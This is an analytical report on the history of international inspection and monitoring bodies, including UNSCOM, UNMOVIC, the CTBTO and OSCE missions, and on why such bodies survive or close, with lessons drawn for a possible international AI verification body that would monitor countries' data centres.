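Grossi defended the accuracy of the agency's work, but governments still have a reason to fear inspections, because another state can use a truthful report for a purpose the inspectors reject. The problem would be at least as serious for an AI monitor, whose records might include the locations, power supplies and security arrangements of a country's largest data centres. A government that expected an attack would have reason to keep these details from inspectors even if it was obeying the rules.

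## Iraq: how weapons inspectors were compromised by intelligence work

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998, depended on governments for most of its experts, equipment and information. Iraq had good reason to fear what inspectors might pass on, because the United States was using the inspections to spy on it. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and wrote rules to keep intelligence agencies out of the new body. UNMOVIC's findings have held up well, but the United States and Britain invaded Iraq despite them.

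### UNSCOM's borrowed staff

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM's job was to check that it did, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. No international inspectorate for these weapons existed at the time, so UNSCOM borrowed inspectors from governments.

By 1998 UNSCOM's New York office had just over 60 staff, more than 40 of them lent by governments, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). In the early years the lending government paid the salary and UNSCOM paid for travel and daily expenses. Governments also supplied surveillance aircraft, laboratories and detection equipment, and the equipment usually came with operators. Some samples went to only one national laboratory for analysis. UNSCOM gave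 Iraq no share of the samples, and Iraq disputed several of the results. The summary acknowledges that it was "sometimes difficult to demonstrate objectively" that lent staff answered only to UNSCOM.

Visiting inspection teams assembled in Bahrain. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA until 1997 and later led UNMOVIC, told Britain's official Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that the teams were briefed at a US base on the way in and debriefed there on the way out. He thought this unwise, and the IAEA did not use the base.

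Lack of money increased UNSCOM's dependence. The Council had required Iraq to pay the full cost of the inspections, but Iraq was selling no oil, so UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations. In 1995 the Council offered to let Iraq sell limited amounts of oil to buy food and medicine, and Iraq accepted in 1996. UNSCOM and the IAEA's Iraq work then received 0.8 per cent of the proceeds. This gave UNSCOM a steady income, but it still borrowed most of its experts.

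UNSCOM achieved a lot this way. By March 1998 it had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions (some of them empty) and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, according to UNSCOM (1998). It had also demolished Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory, and uncovered work on the nerve agent VX that Iraq had not declared.

### What is documented about the spying, and what is not

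Scott Ritter, an American inspector, resigned in 1998 and accused the Clinton administration of undermining the inspections. Details of the spying began to come out in January 1999, a few weeks after the inspectors left Iraq and American and British aircraft bombed the country.

The American government confirmed one operation, in which it installed equipment in Iraq at UNSCOM's request to intercept the Iraqi security services' coded radio messages, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The Washington Post reported that the Americans gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the parts of the intercepts that concerned weapons and kept the rest. Administration officials blamed Iraq for this, saying the same services guarded both the hidden weapons and Saddam Hussein.

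There is also good evidence that intelligence officers served on the inspection teams. American officials told The New York Times that spies had worked undercover on the teams, according to a January 1999 story quoted in Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness*. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that this "certainly happened", though he did not know how often.

The most damaging report is less certain. In March 1999 The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials and documents, described a second operation that began in 1996. UNSCOM used equipment to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to Baghdad, and the American technicians who ran it had reportedly hidden antennas inside to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation, unlike the first, had nothing to do with banned weapons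 and that UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekéus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing about it. The White House refused to discuss the details.

Two further claims remain allegations. Sources in Annan's office said that intelligence gathered through UNSCOM had helped the Americans choose targets for the December 1998 bombing. Ritter wrote that a team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have organised the coup. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* notes that Ritter did not provide proof of all his claims. It also quotes a White House spokesman who denied that intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM was used for "regime-change activities".

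In all these accounts, the United States captured part of UNSCOM's operations and used them to take information out, but it did not alter UNSCOM's conclusions about Iraq's weapons, and no one has shown that it did. The spying does not explain Iraq's defiance either. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes since 1991, and it stopped the inspections in August 1998, five months before the first of these reports. But UNMOVIC later listed fear of foreign intelligence-gathering among the likely reasons for Iraq's concealment, and the disclosures made UNSCOM much harder to defend. Russia called for its abolition. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, Ekéus thought UNSCOM was arguably the most successful inspection regime in the history of disarmament, and he blamed Britain for pushing through its dissolution despite American doubts.

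### What UNMOVIC changed

In March 1999 a UN panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended that the UN employ its own inspectors wherever possible. The Council included this in UNMOVIC's mandate, and Blix, who took charge in March 2000, added further safeguards.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Mostly on loan from governments | UN employees, some on short contracts |
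| Money | Frozen assets and donations, then 0.8 per cent of Iraq's oil sales | A share of Iraq's oil sales from the start |
| Intelligence | Supplied by governments that also used the inspections to collect their own | Inward only, through one office and the chairman |
| Equipment | Mainly from governments | Mostly bought through the UN |
| Samples | Sometimes one laboratory, no share for Iraq | At least two laboratories, one portion for Iraq and one in reserve |

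UN employees may not take instructions from any government. By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had 75 professional staff of 30 nationalities at its headquarters and more than 200 people in Iraq. The trained inspectors on its reserve list came from over 50 countries. UNMOVIC's teams travelled through Cyprus instead of Bahrain.

UNMOVIC inherited its oil money from UNSCOM but, unlike UNSCOM, could hire its own staff. No donor could cut off the money, and UNMOVIC did not have to win a budget vote like the one Russia and its allies contested at the OPCW in 2018. An AI verification body could be funded in a similar way by a fee on advanced chips, although the few countries where the chip companies are based would have to agree to collect it.

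The new rules were less strict in practice than on paper. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that inspectors probably did tell intelligence agencies whether a tip had proved right. He also described a leak through the College of Commissioners, a group of sixteen advisers appointed by the Secretary-General. In March 2003 its British and American members gave their foreign ministers an UNMOVIC document on unresolved weapons questions that other Security Council members did not have access to. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, treated it as revealing Iraqi obstruction, although it dealt mainly with the 1990s.

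UNMOVIC still needed American U-2 spy planes. Iraq objected to them until Blix proposed adding French, Russian and German aircraft. He suspected that Iraq found an international operation less humiliating than an American one.

### What 731 inspections found

Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years before agreeing to admit it in September 2002. Blix thought Iraq agreed mainly because American forces were gathering nearby. Between 27 November 2002 and 17 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *5710th meeting* (2007). The IAEA carried out another 237 inspections. Iraq never denied them entry, and the only delay Blix recalled was about 15 minutes at Saddam's palaces. Iraq was less helpful with private interviews. Inspectors asked to interview 54 scientists in private and managed to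 see 14.

The inspectors found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* lists what they did find, including 14 empty rocket warheads that could have carried chemical weapons and 231 illegally imported missile engines. They ruled Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile illegal because it had flown about 180 kilometres in a test, and they supervised the destruction of about 70 of the missiles. They also watched Iraq dig up bombs that it said it had destroyed in 1991. Excavations by UNMOVIC, and earlier by UNSCOM, accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs, which broadly supported Iraq's claim.

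UNMOVIC did not declare Iraq free of weapons. Many items from the old programmes remained unaccounted for, but Blix (2003) told governments in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that such items existed.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that there were no stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had revived the programmes. The group had relatively free access to the country for more than six times as long as UNMOVIC, according to *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, an assessment by the verification specialist Trevor Findlay in Arms Control Today. The group's finding is more credible because the government that paid for the search had gone to war believing the opposite.

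UNMOVIC was closer to the truth than the British and American governments, even though its chairman, Blix, also privately believed in 2002 that Iraq still had banned weapons. He thought the British government's September dossier plausible. The dossier stated that the weapons existed, although UNSCOM, whose work lay behind much of it, had said only that items were missing. Blix kept his belief private because he saw his job as investigating for the Council and reporting to it, and thought accusations should be left to governments. He was most suspicious about anthrax, but the case rested partly on a CIA document that the Americans would not show him, so he refused to assert that Iraq had any.

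Independence made that refusal easier, because Blix answered to the Council and his inspectors did not depend on a government for their jobs. He also thought UNMOVIC avoided some errors because it rarely dealt with paid informants, who tend to say what their questioners want to hear. UNMOVIC also benefited from much better access and better detectors than UNSCOM had, and its caution was more likely to prove right because Iraq's weapons were already gone.

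### Whether inspectors could have managed without national intelligence

UNSCOM can be defended on the grounds that its inspectors would have found much less without national intelligence, which is probably true of the first few years. From 1991 to 1993 it relied largely on governments to identify suspicious sites, and aerial and satellite images showed Iraq moving weapons parts and destroying things it had not declared. Blix also valued such help, and told the Council in March 2003 that he would prefer twice as much good information about sites to twice as many inspectors (speech reproduced by Al-Bab).

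Intelligence mattered less to UNSCOM's main achievement, the destruction of weapons. Blix told the Council in June 2003 that Iraq itself had declared almost all the weapons destroyed before 1998. The destruction of missiles was finished before 1993 and that of chemical weapons before 1994. If the Post's account is correct, the Americans hid their antennas in 1996, when few weapons were left to find. But Iraq did not declare everything willingly. It kept revising its declarations as inspectors exposed gaps in them, sometimes with the help of intelligence.

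Inspectors made their hardest discoveries by combining several kinds of evidence. According to UNMOVIC (2005), they used defectors' accounts, records from foreign suppliers, chemical samples and their own visits to establish that Iraq had hidden work on VX. They had suspected a biological weapons programme for years before Iraq admitted to one in 1995. That August, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected, and Iraq handed over a large cache of documents it had hidden on a chicken farm.

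Governments will still send tips under a one-way rule. UNMOVIC received about 100 and had time to check about 30. None led to a banned chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, though British tips led to a stash of nuclear documents and, Blix thought, to some missile engines. The results are a poor test of the value of good intelligence, because Iraq had almost nothing left to find. They do show that the agencies' sources were weak, and Blix thought London and Washington should have realised this when the searches found no banned weapons.

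So the defence justifies accepting intelligence, as UNMOVIC and the UN panel on North Korea did, but not letting intelligence agencies staff the teams or install the equipment. UNMOVIC's rule had a drawback, since a government that gets little back may share less. Hiring independent experts is also slow. UNMOVIC had almost three years to recruit and train its inspectors while Iraq kept them out, whereas UNSCOM had to send its first team within about two months. An AI verification body that needed specialists at short notice would have the same difficulty as UNSCOM, and a country would have good reason to suspect a foreign technician who came to install sensors in its data centres.

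### The invasion and the closure of UNMOVIC

In February and March 2003 Iraq became more cooperative, and Blix's reports to the Council became more positive. He found it curious that Britain and the United States concluded just then that inspections were useless. In February he had warned the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that it would be paradoxical to invade with 250,000 men and find very little. France, Russia and China opposed an attack, and the United States went ahead without a Council majority for a resolution that implied a right to use force. The UN ordered its staff out on 17 March, and the war began two days later.

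No one had vetoed the inspections or ended their mandate. In April Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC could resume limited work in Baghdad within about two weeks (Blix, 2003, *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*). But the United States and its allies, which had accused Iraq of obstructing inspectors, now controlled the country. They refused UNMOVIC access and used their own search teams. UNMOVIC never returned, and it never saw the documents or interviews behind the Iraq Survey Group's report.

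UNMOVIC nevertheless survived for another four years, because its mandate had no end date. From soon after the invasion, the United States and Britain wanted to close it, but that required a new resolution, which Russia could veto. In the meantime, about 60 staff in New York studied satellite images, trained inspectors and organised the archives, on a budget of about $12 million a year.

On 29 June 2007 the Security Council closed UNMOVIC by fourteen votes to none. Russia abstained because UNMOVIC had never certified that Iraq was disarmed, according to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC*. UNMOVIC's last head, Demetrius Perricos, told the Council that 25 Al Samoud 2 missiles, 326 missile engines and more than 7,900 pieces of equipment with possible weapons uses were still unaccounted for. He said the Council would have to decide whether to accept this "residue of uncertainty".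 France and Russia had earlier wanted to keep UNMOVIC's expertise within the UN, and Findlay had proposed a permanent inspectorate, but the Council did not create one. When UNMOVIC closed, the Council returned its unspent money to Iraq.

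## Monitoring that needs no new vote: test-ban sensors and OSCE expert missions

Governments can agree in advance when a monitor may act, so that it needs no new decision once a dispute has begun. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), for example, runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear explosions, under a treaty that has never taken legal effect. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a forum of 57 states that includes Russia and the United States, lets a minority of its members send experts to investigate another member. Its large monitoring mission in Ukraine, by contrast, needed every member's agreement, and ended in 2022.

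### How the test-ban network came to run without its treaty

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed inspections. According to Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three a year, but the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

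The Group of Scientific Experts, attached to the disarmament conference in Geneva, spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods later used in the 1996 test-ban treaty. The treaty's new organisation took over the work begun in the group's third technical test and was told to move from the trial network to the permanent one without a break. Daley, who writes about limits on AI, treats this as evidence that joint technical testing can come before a political agreement. He adds that the group had existing arms-control institutions to build on and that AI is developing too fast for a twenty-year process, so he proposes short rounds of tests involving laboratories, chip makers and government agencies.

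The 1996 test-ban treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the Berlin research institute SWP. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

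The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission, usually called the CTBTO, to build the network in the meantime. *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* (Johnson, 1996) reports that the chair had to suspend the meeting two days after it began in November 1996, because governments could not agree on the budget, structure or staff. The secretariat still opened in Vienna the following March, according to the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*.

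Under its founding resolution (reprinted with the treaty in CTBTO, 2023), the interim commission exists until the treaty's members finish their first conference, which they cannot hold until the treaty takes effect. A state that blocks the treaty by refusing to ratify it therefore also prolongs the commission.

### The sensors, their hosts and their data

The network uses four kinds of sensor, described in CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*.

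| Type | Stations | What they pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Shock waves travelling through the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound waves in the air too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases |

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations can detect an explosion, locate it and estimate its power. Radioactive traces are direct evidence that the explosion was nuclear. The full network would have 337 facilities in 89 countries, including sixteen laboratories. The CTBTO had certified 307 (91 per cent) by February 2026. Almost 90 per cent were already running in August 2014, according to *A new era of nuclear test verification* in Physics Today, so there has been very little progress on the last tenth. The treaty lists each station's location, and the CTBTO cannot move a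 station to a more willing country without the agreement of the states affected.

The host country owns each station, and a local institution usually operates it under contract. Under the treaty, the organisation pays to build and run most facilities, but for auxiliary seismic stations it mainly covers upgrades and data transmission. Signatories share the costs much as OPCW members do, and one that has not paid in full after 365 days loses its vote, according to CTBTO (2022). SWP reported that the American contribution for 2026 was still outstanding in August of that year. A large contributor can leave the CTBTO short of money by not paying, although no state can close it with a veto.

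Primary seismic stations send their data to Vienna continuously, while auxiliary stations send theirs on request. Each station adds a digital signature to its data, and devices on the equipment detect tampering. These measures matter because the operators work in countries that might want to hide something. All members have equal access to the raw data and the analysis, so a government that distrusts the CTBTO's analysts can ask its own scientists to check. An AI monitor could share sensor records in a similar way. The public has more limited access, though researchers can obtain selected data.

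The analysts in Vienna locate events, estimate their size and screen out those that look natural or clearly non-nuclear. They do not accuse anyone of a test. The treaty leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to its members, who may also use their own satellites and intelligence. This probably helps the organisation survive, since it never has to issue a verdict that a major power would want to suppress. But governments can also reach different conclusions from the same data, with no one to decide between them.

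### What the network detected in North Korea

The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. North Korea had not signed the treaty, but detection did not require its cooperation because seismic waves from its test site reached stations in other countries.

An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, producing strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, usually producing stronger shear waves. Comparing the two types of wave helps analysts recognise an explosion but not determine whether it was nuclear or chemical, so they also look for radioactive material that has escaped from underground. They have usually found it after North Korean tests, but not always, because much depends on whether the cavity left by the explosion leaks or collapses, according to Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs*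 (2017).

These cases were relatively easy because North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests and announced them. Nobody had to use the network's data to prove that a government was lying. A much harder case for the data came in 2026.

### The American allegation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a "yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020. In his speech, printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he said China had used decoupling to hide its testing. Decoupling means setting off a device in a large underground cavity, so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

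The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this (CTBTO, 2026). Five days later, a Chinese ambassador cited his reply as a refutation of the American claim (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the exact time of the alleged test and a seismic magnitude of 2.75. Floyd then said the network had recorded two very small events at that time, twelve seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so the data alone could not show what had caused them (CTBTO (2026)).

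Floyd's two statements are technically compatible, because an event can be too small to show the characteristics of a test. But the first sounded like a denial, and in the second he admitted that the CTBTO did not know. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, points out that it remains unclear why he did not mention the two events at the start. The CTBTO had also oversold its network. In October 2025 Floyd said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO (2025)), but by the organisation's own figures this is not true of small tests.

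Outside experts disagreed about the signals. SWP leans towards a nuclear test as the cause and suggests that the second signal could have come from the cavity collapsing after the explosion. The State Department estimated the yield at 10 tonnes, assuming no decoupling. Decoupling in hard rock might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so the true yield could have been 200 to 400 tonnes, more than expected from the non-nuclear experiments that the treaty allows.

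The Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR was more cautious. It found strong compressional waves, which can indicate an explosion, but noted that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR said it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The locations are also uncertain. Floyd's coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, which does not fit a single collapsing cavity unless the estimates are far off. Osugi puts both events more than 100 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, whereas SWP puts the source directly beneath it. NORSAR's caution seems better justified by the public evidence.

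The United States may know more than it has published. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw would not say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. The Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that on 23 February he based the public case on data from the CTBTO's station in Kazakhstan and called the event a "probable explosion". China was relying on a statement from the same organisation. The shared data did not settle the dispute, but they let outsiders see that the published evidence was weaker than the accusation.

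The case also showed how a host country can limit the network. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, a 2020 American report said that China had been blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. Yeaw added that China had refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. Kazakhstan's station still recorded the signals, but data from one distant station could not show what they were. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its own detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

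### The inspections that nobody can request

The treaty has a procedure for cases like this, but members can use it only once the treaty is in force. A government under suspicion would have 48 hours to answer another member's questions. Any member could also request an on-site inspection based on data from the network, its own intelligence or both.

An Executive Council of 51 members would decide on an inspection request within 96 hours, and approval would need 30 votes. Twenty-two members could therefore stop an inspection by voting against it or abstaining, but no single state could. The country facing inspection could join the discussion but not vote. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request and could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. After their first progress report, due within 25 days, the inspection would continue unless a majority of the council voted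 to stop it, so inaction would favour the side that wanted the inspection, as it favours the side that wants action under snapback.

The host could still restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, and a government that had broken the ban might refuse entry. But that refusal would be a breach, whereas China breaks no inspection rule by keeping the CTBTO out today. An inspection would also have to take place soon after the event. The United States made its detailed allegation more than five years later, when much of the physical evidence would probably have gone.

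Russia's withdrawal of its ratification made this procedure less likely to become available. Russia said it wanted equal footing with the United States, which had never ratified. The immediate effect was small, because the treaty was not in force and Russia remained a signatory. Signatories must still respect the treaty's purpose, and in 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council agreed that any nuclear test would defeat that purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). But inspections now cannot begin until Russia ratifies again and eight other states ratify.

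### The mission in Ukraine that needed consensus

The OSCE sent its Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine in March 2014, with Russia's agreement. Unarmed civilian monitors watched the fighting and later the ceasefire in the east, and published daily reports. They could visit villages, talk to residents and record which weapons each side had moved, none of which a distant sensor can do.

The OSCE decides by consensus, so any of its 57 members could block the mission's renewal. Russia did so in March 2022, a month after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the mission closed. The daily reports were already public, so Russia could not withdraw them by ending the mandate.

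The mission's staff had less protection. Some were still in detention in 2026, according to *The release of OSCE SMM staff members is a prerequisite*, a statement by the Civic Solidarity Platform, a network of human rights groups. In it, the network accuses Russia of torturing monitors. When the OSCE said that year it was ready to help monitor a future ceasefire, the network replied that governments must first ask whether they can keep new monitors safe while earlier ones are still detained. An AI verification body would face a similar question if it employed local technicians, who might have to stay in the country after its mandate ended.

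### How the Moscow Mechanism avoids consensus

The OSCE's members, including the Soviet Union, adopted the Moscow Mechanism in 1991 to investigate human rights problems. Ten or more members can set up a mission of independent experts when they see an especially serious threat to human rights commitments in another member, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE to launch Moscow Mechanism to investigate Russia’s militarization of Ukrainian children*. That is less than a fifth of the membership, and the state under investigation cannot block the decision.

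For the war in Ukraine, governments used a different route within the same mechanism, paragraph 8. They first consulted Ukraine, where the events had taken place. The OSCE's *1369th Special Plenary Meeting of the Permanent Council* records the first wartime request, by 45 states. Governments had made five such requests by the spring of 2026, according to the UK government's *Joint statement on the invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* (2026). One mission, in 2023, investigated the deportation of Ukrainian children, and a later request concerned Russia's treatment of Ukrainian prisoners of war (OSCE's *Journal of the 1535th Plenary Meeting of the Permanent Council*).

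On 14 May 2026, 41 states asked for a sixth mission, on the militarisation and indoctrination of Ukrainian children. Ukraine chose three experts from a standing list, according to *Ukraine appoints three experts following the invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* (2026), a notice from ODIHR, the OSCE's human rights office. They presented their report on 9 July, eight weeks after the request (ODIHR, *Experts present Moscow Mechanism report on Ukrainian children to OSCE Permanent Council*, 2026). For North Korea, governments had to create a new eleven-country team, which took far longer to produce its first report.

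The experts found that the indoctrination was a systematic state policy and a crime against humanity, according to Babel's *The OSCE Moscow Mechanism has recognized that Russia's militarization of Ukrainian children* (2026). So unlike the CTBTO, they judge what they find. Russia had a duty to cooperate but refused, so the experts could not check conditions inside Russia for themselves. They could still use evidence from elsewhere.

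Russia can also object that Ukraine, a party to the war, picked the investigators. The standing list limits Ukraine's choice but does not remove the objection. Each mission ends with its report, so governments have to make a new request for any further investigation. The mechanism covers only human rights and never replaced the mission that Russia closed. Three experts working for eight weeks can establish a pattern of abuse, but they cannot watch a ceasefire line every day.

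### What each design gives up to survive

The CTBTO monitors continuously and shares its data, but it has no power to judge and, for now, no right to enter a country. This works for large explosions, which analysts can recognise from signals detected abroad, but works poorly for small ones, which require a site visit. The Moscow Mechanism can give governments a public finding within weeks, but it does not monitor continuously and has no access to the accused state's territory if that state refuses to cooperate. The Ukraine mission, unlike the other two, had monitors on the ground every day, but Russia could end it by refusing to renew it.

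An AI agreement could combine parts of these designs by keeping permanent sensors running and letting a minority of members order an expert inquiry when the readings looked suspicious. Without the accused government's help, the experts could interview former employees and study released models, but they could not enter a data centre.

The OSCE's consensus rule also protects the Moscow Mechanism, which has no expiry date. Russia could abolish the mechanism only if all the other members agreed, including Ukraine.

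## Which rules decided whether a monitor survived

The clearest difference between the monitors that lasted and those that did not is whether they had to stop work when governments failed to agree.

| Body | Who created it | If no one votes | Who can block a finding | Who appoints staff | Who pays | Who grants access | How it ended or continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on North Korea | Security Council | Expires after a year | Any of its own experts | UN Secretary-General | UN members | Other governments, case by case | Russian veto, 2024 |
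| Eleven-country team on North Korea | Its member governments | Continues | Its members | Its members | Its members | No one; it works from outside | Continues |
| JIM, Syria | Security Council | Expires after a year | No state | UN Secretary-General | UN members | Syria | Russian vetoes, 2017 |
| OPCW investigators, Syria | Two-thirds vote of OPCW members | Continues, but needs a budget | No state | OPCW's head | OPCW members, some donors | Syria, which refused until 2025 | Continues |
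| IIIM, Syria | UN General Assembly | Continues, but needs a budget | Issues no public findings | UN Secretary-General | Donors, then UN members | Syria, to a limited extent since 2026 | Continues |
| UN panel on Iran, revived in 2025 | Security Council | Expires after a year | Made no findings | Secretary-General, but the committee did not approve his names | UN members | Never sought | Russian and Chinese vetoes, 2026 |
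| IAEA, Iran | Its own treaty | Continues | No single state | IAEA's head | IAEA members | Iran | Continues without access to key sites |
| UNSCOM, Iraq | Security Council | Continues | No state | Mostly governments that lent them | Iraqi assets, donors, then Iraqi oil | Iraq | Council replaced it, 1999 |
| UNMOVIC, Iraq | Security Council | Continues | No state | Its chairman | Iraqi oil | Iraq, then the occupying powers | Council closed it, 2007 |
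| CTBTO | Treaty signatories | Continues | Issues no verdicts | Its head | Signatories | Countries that host stations | Continues |
| OSCE mission in Ukraine | OSCE members, by consensus | Expires | No state | Mostly governments that lent them | OSCE members | Ukraine and whoever held the ground | Russia blocked consensus, 2022 |
| Moscow Mechanism | OSCE members, by consensus | Continues, though each mission ends with its report | No state | In Ukraine's case, Ukraine, from a standing list | OSCE members | The state under investigation | Continues |

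The UN panel on Mali also needed renewal, and a Russian veto ended it in 2023. Including Mali, five of the thirteen bodies needed a new decision to continue. Russia's refusal ended all five, and China joined Russia in refusing in the case of Iran. The other eight could continue without a new decision, and no single state has closed any of them. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC did close, but only after the Council passed a new resolution that no permanent member vetoed.

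Access mattered much less to a monitor's survival. The IAEA, the OPCW's investigators and UNMOVIC all survived long periods when a government kept them out.

### What the protective rules cost

Continuation by default protects a monitor whether or not it is still useful. UNMOVIC spent four years and nearly $50 million after the invasion of Iraq with nothing to inspect. The same rule would protect a monitor that a government or company had come to control. It also gives a state that changes its mind no way out, which was Russia's fairest complaint about the North Korea sanctions. Regular reviews would restore some oversight, provided that the body kept running unless a majority voted to close it.

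On the North Korea panel, one expert out of eight could keep a finding out of a report. OPCW staff publish without any government's agreement, but they lose a check on their findings because they don't have to persuade a hostile colleague first. Recording dissent in footnotes keeps part of that check because experts have to object publicly. But a government could tell its national to dissent from everything, which would always give the accused state an objection to quote.

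Hiring staff on merit takes time, and governments may share less with people they did not send. Merit hiring also does not help if a hostile state can keep the posts empty, as happened with the Iran panel. To prevent this, appointments could take effect unless a majority objected, but biased candidates would then be harder to stop.

International bodies had assured funding before any of these monitors existed. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) describes the European Commission for the Danube, which governments set up in 1856 to keep the river open to shipping. The commission could collect tolls and borrow money, and when war brought it close to bankruptcy in 1866, it issued bonds against the tolls. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), founded in 1930 to handle German war reparations, also earned its own income, which saved it from bankruptcy during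 the Second World War. Its board had promised neutrality, but some of its wartime operations benefited Germany, and because the bank funded itself, no government could stop them by withholding a contribution. Ranjit Lall, a political scientist, thinks people worry too much about such "runaway bureaucracies" and that states pursuing narrow political interests do more damage to an institution's performance.

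A minority trigger lets a few states start an inquiry or a penalty even if the rest object. Ten states can start a Moscow Mechanism mission, a third of the OPCW's members can call a special session, and a single participant in the Iran deal could begin snapback. A lower threshold makes the trigger easier to misuse, as the disputed American attempt at snapback in 2020 suggests.

A monitor's archive can outlive its mandate if another institution has a duty to keep it. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examined 26 major organisations that had ended and found that legal arrangements or assets carried over in 21 of them. The main burden of keeping a monitor's archive is security, because the files may name witnesses and informants whose identities must be protected long after the inspectors who promised confidentiality have left.

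### Why international organisations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied survival across a much larger group of 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2006. Each had a charter, at least three member states and its own administration. By 2016, 216 of them had ceased to exist. She used survival analysis, which estimates how a feature changes the risk that an organisation that has lasted until a given year will cease to exist in that year, and followed it with four case studies.

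Organisations tended to end around the world wars, the Great Depression, decolonisation and the end of the Cold War. Those with few members ended more often. The risk was highest in an organisation's first three decades and levelled off at about fifty years. Security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as those that set postal or measurement standards. In the two periods she examined most closely, 1939–1949 and 1968–1978, a broad mandate and strong central powers gave little protection. She warns that the link between membership and survival may exist partly because successful organisations attract members.

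Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested the effect of design more directly. They selected 150 organisations from a list of 534, mostly at random within each region and policy field, but also included prominent ones such as the UN and NATO. By 2014, 36 had ceased to exist without a successor, 16 had been replaced by new organisations, and nine had been absorbed into existing ones.

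The size of the secretariat made the biggest difference. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff were much less likely to die, and only four of them did, including the League of Nations. For large secretariats after 1945, the model's coefficient was −2.22, which means their yearly risk of death was about a ninth of a small organisation's (*e*^−2.22 ≈ 0.11). The standard error is 0.86, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a fiftieth to three-fifths.

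The staff data could also exaggerate the effect, because exact numbers were missing for a third of the sample, mostly organisations that had failed. When Debre and Dijkstra found no sign of a large bureaucracy in the historical literature, they counted the organisation as small, so they may have misclassified some large organisations that failed.

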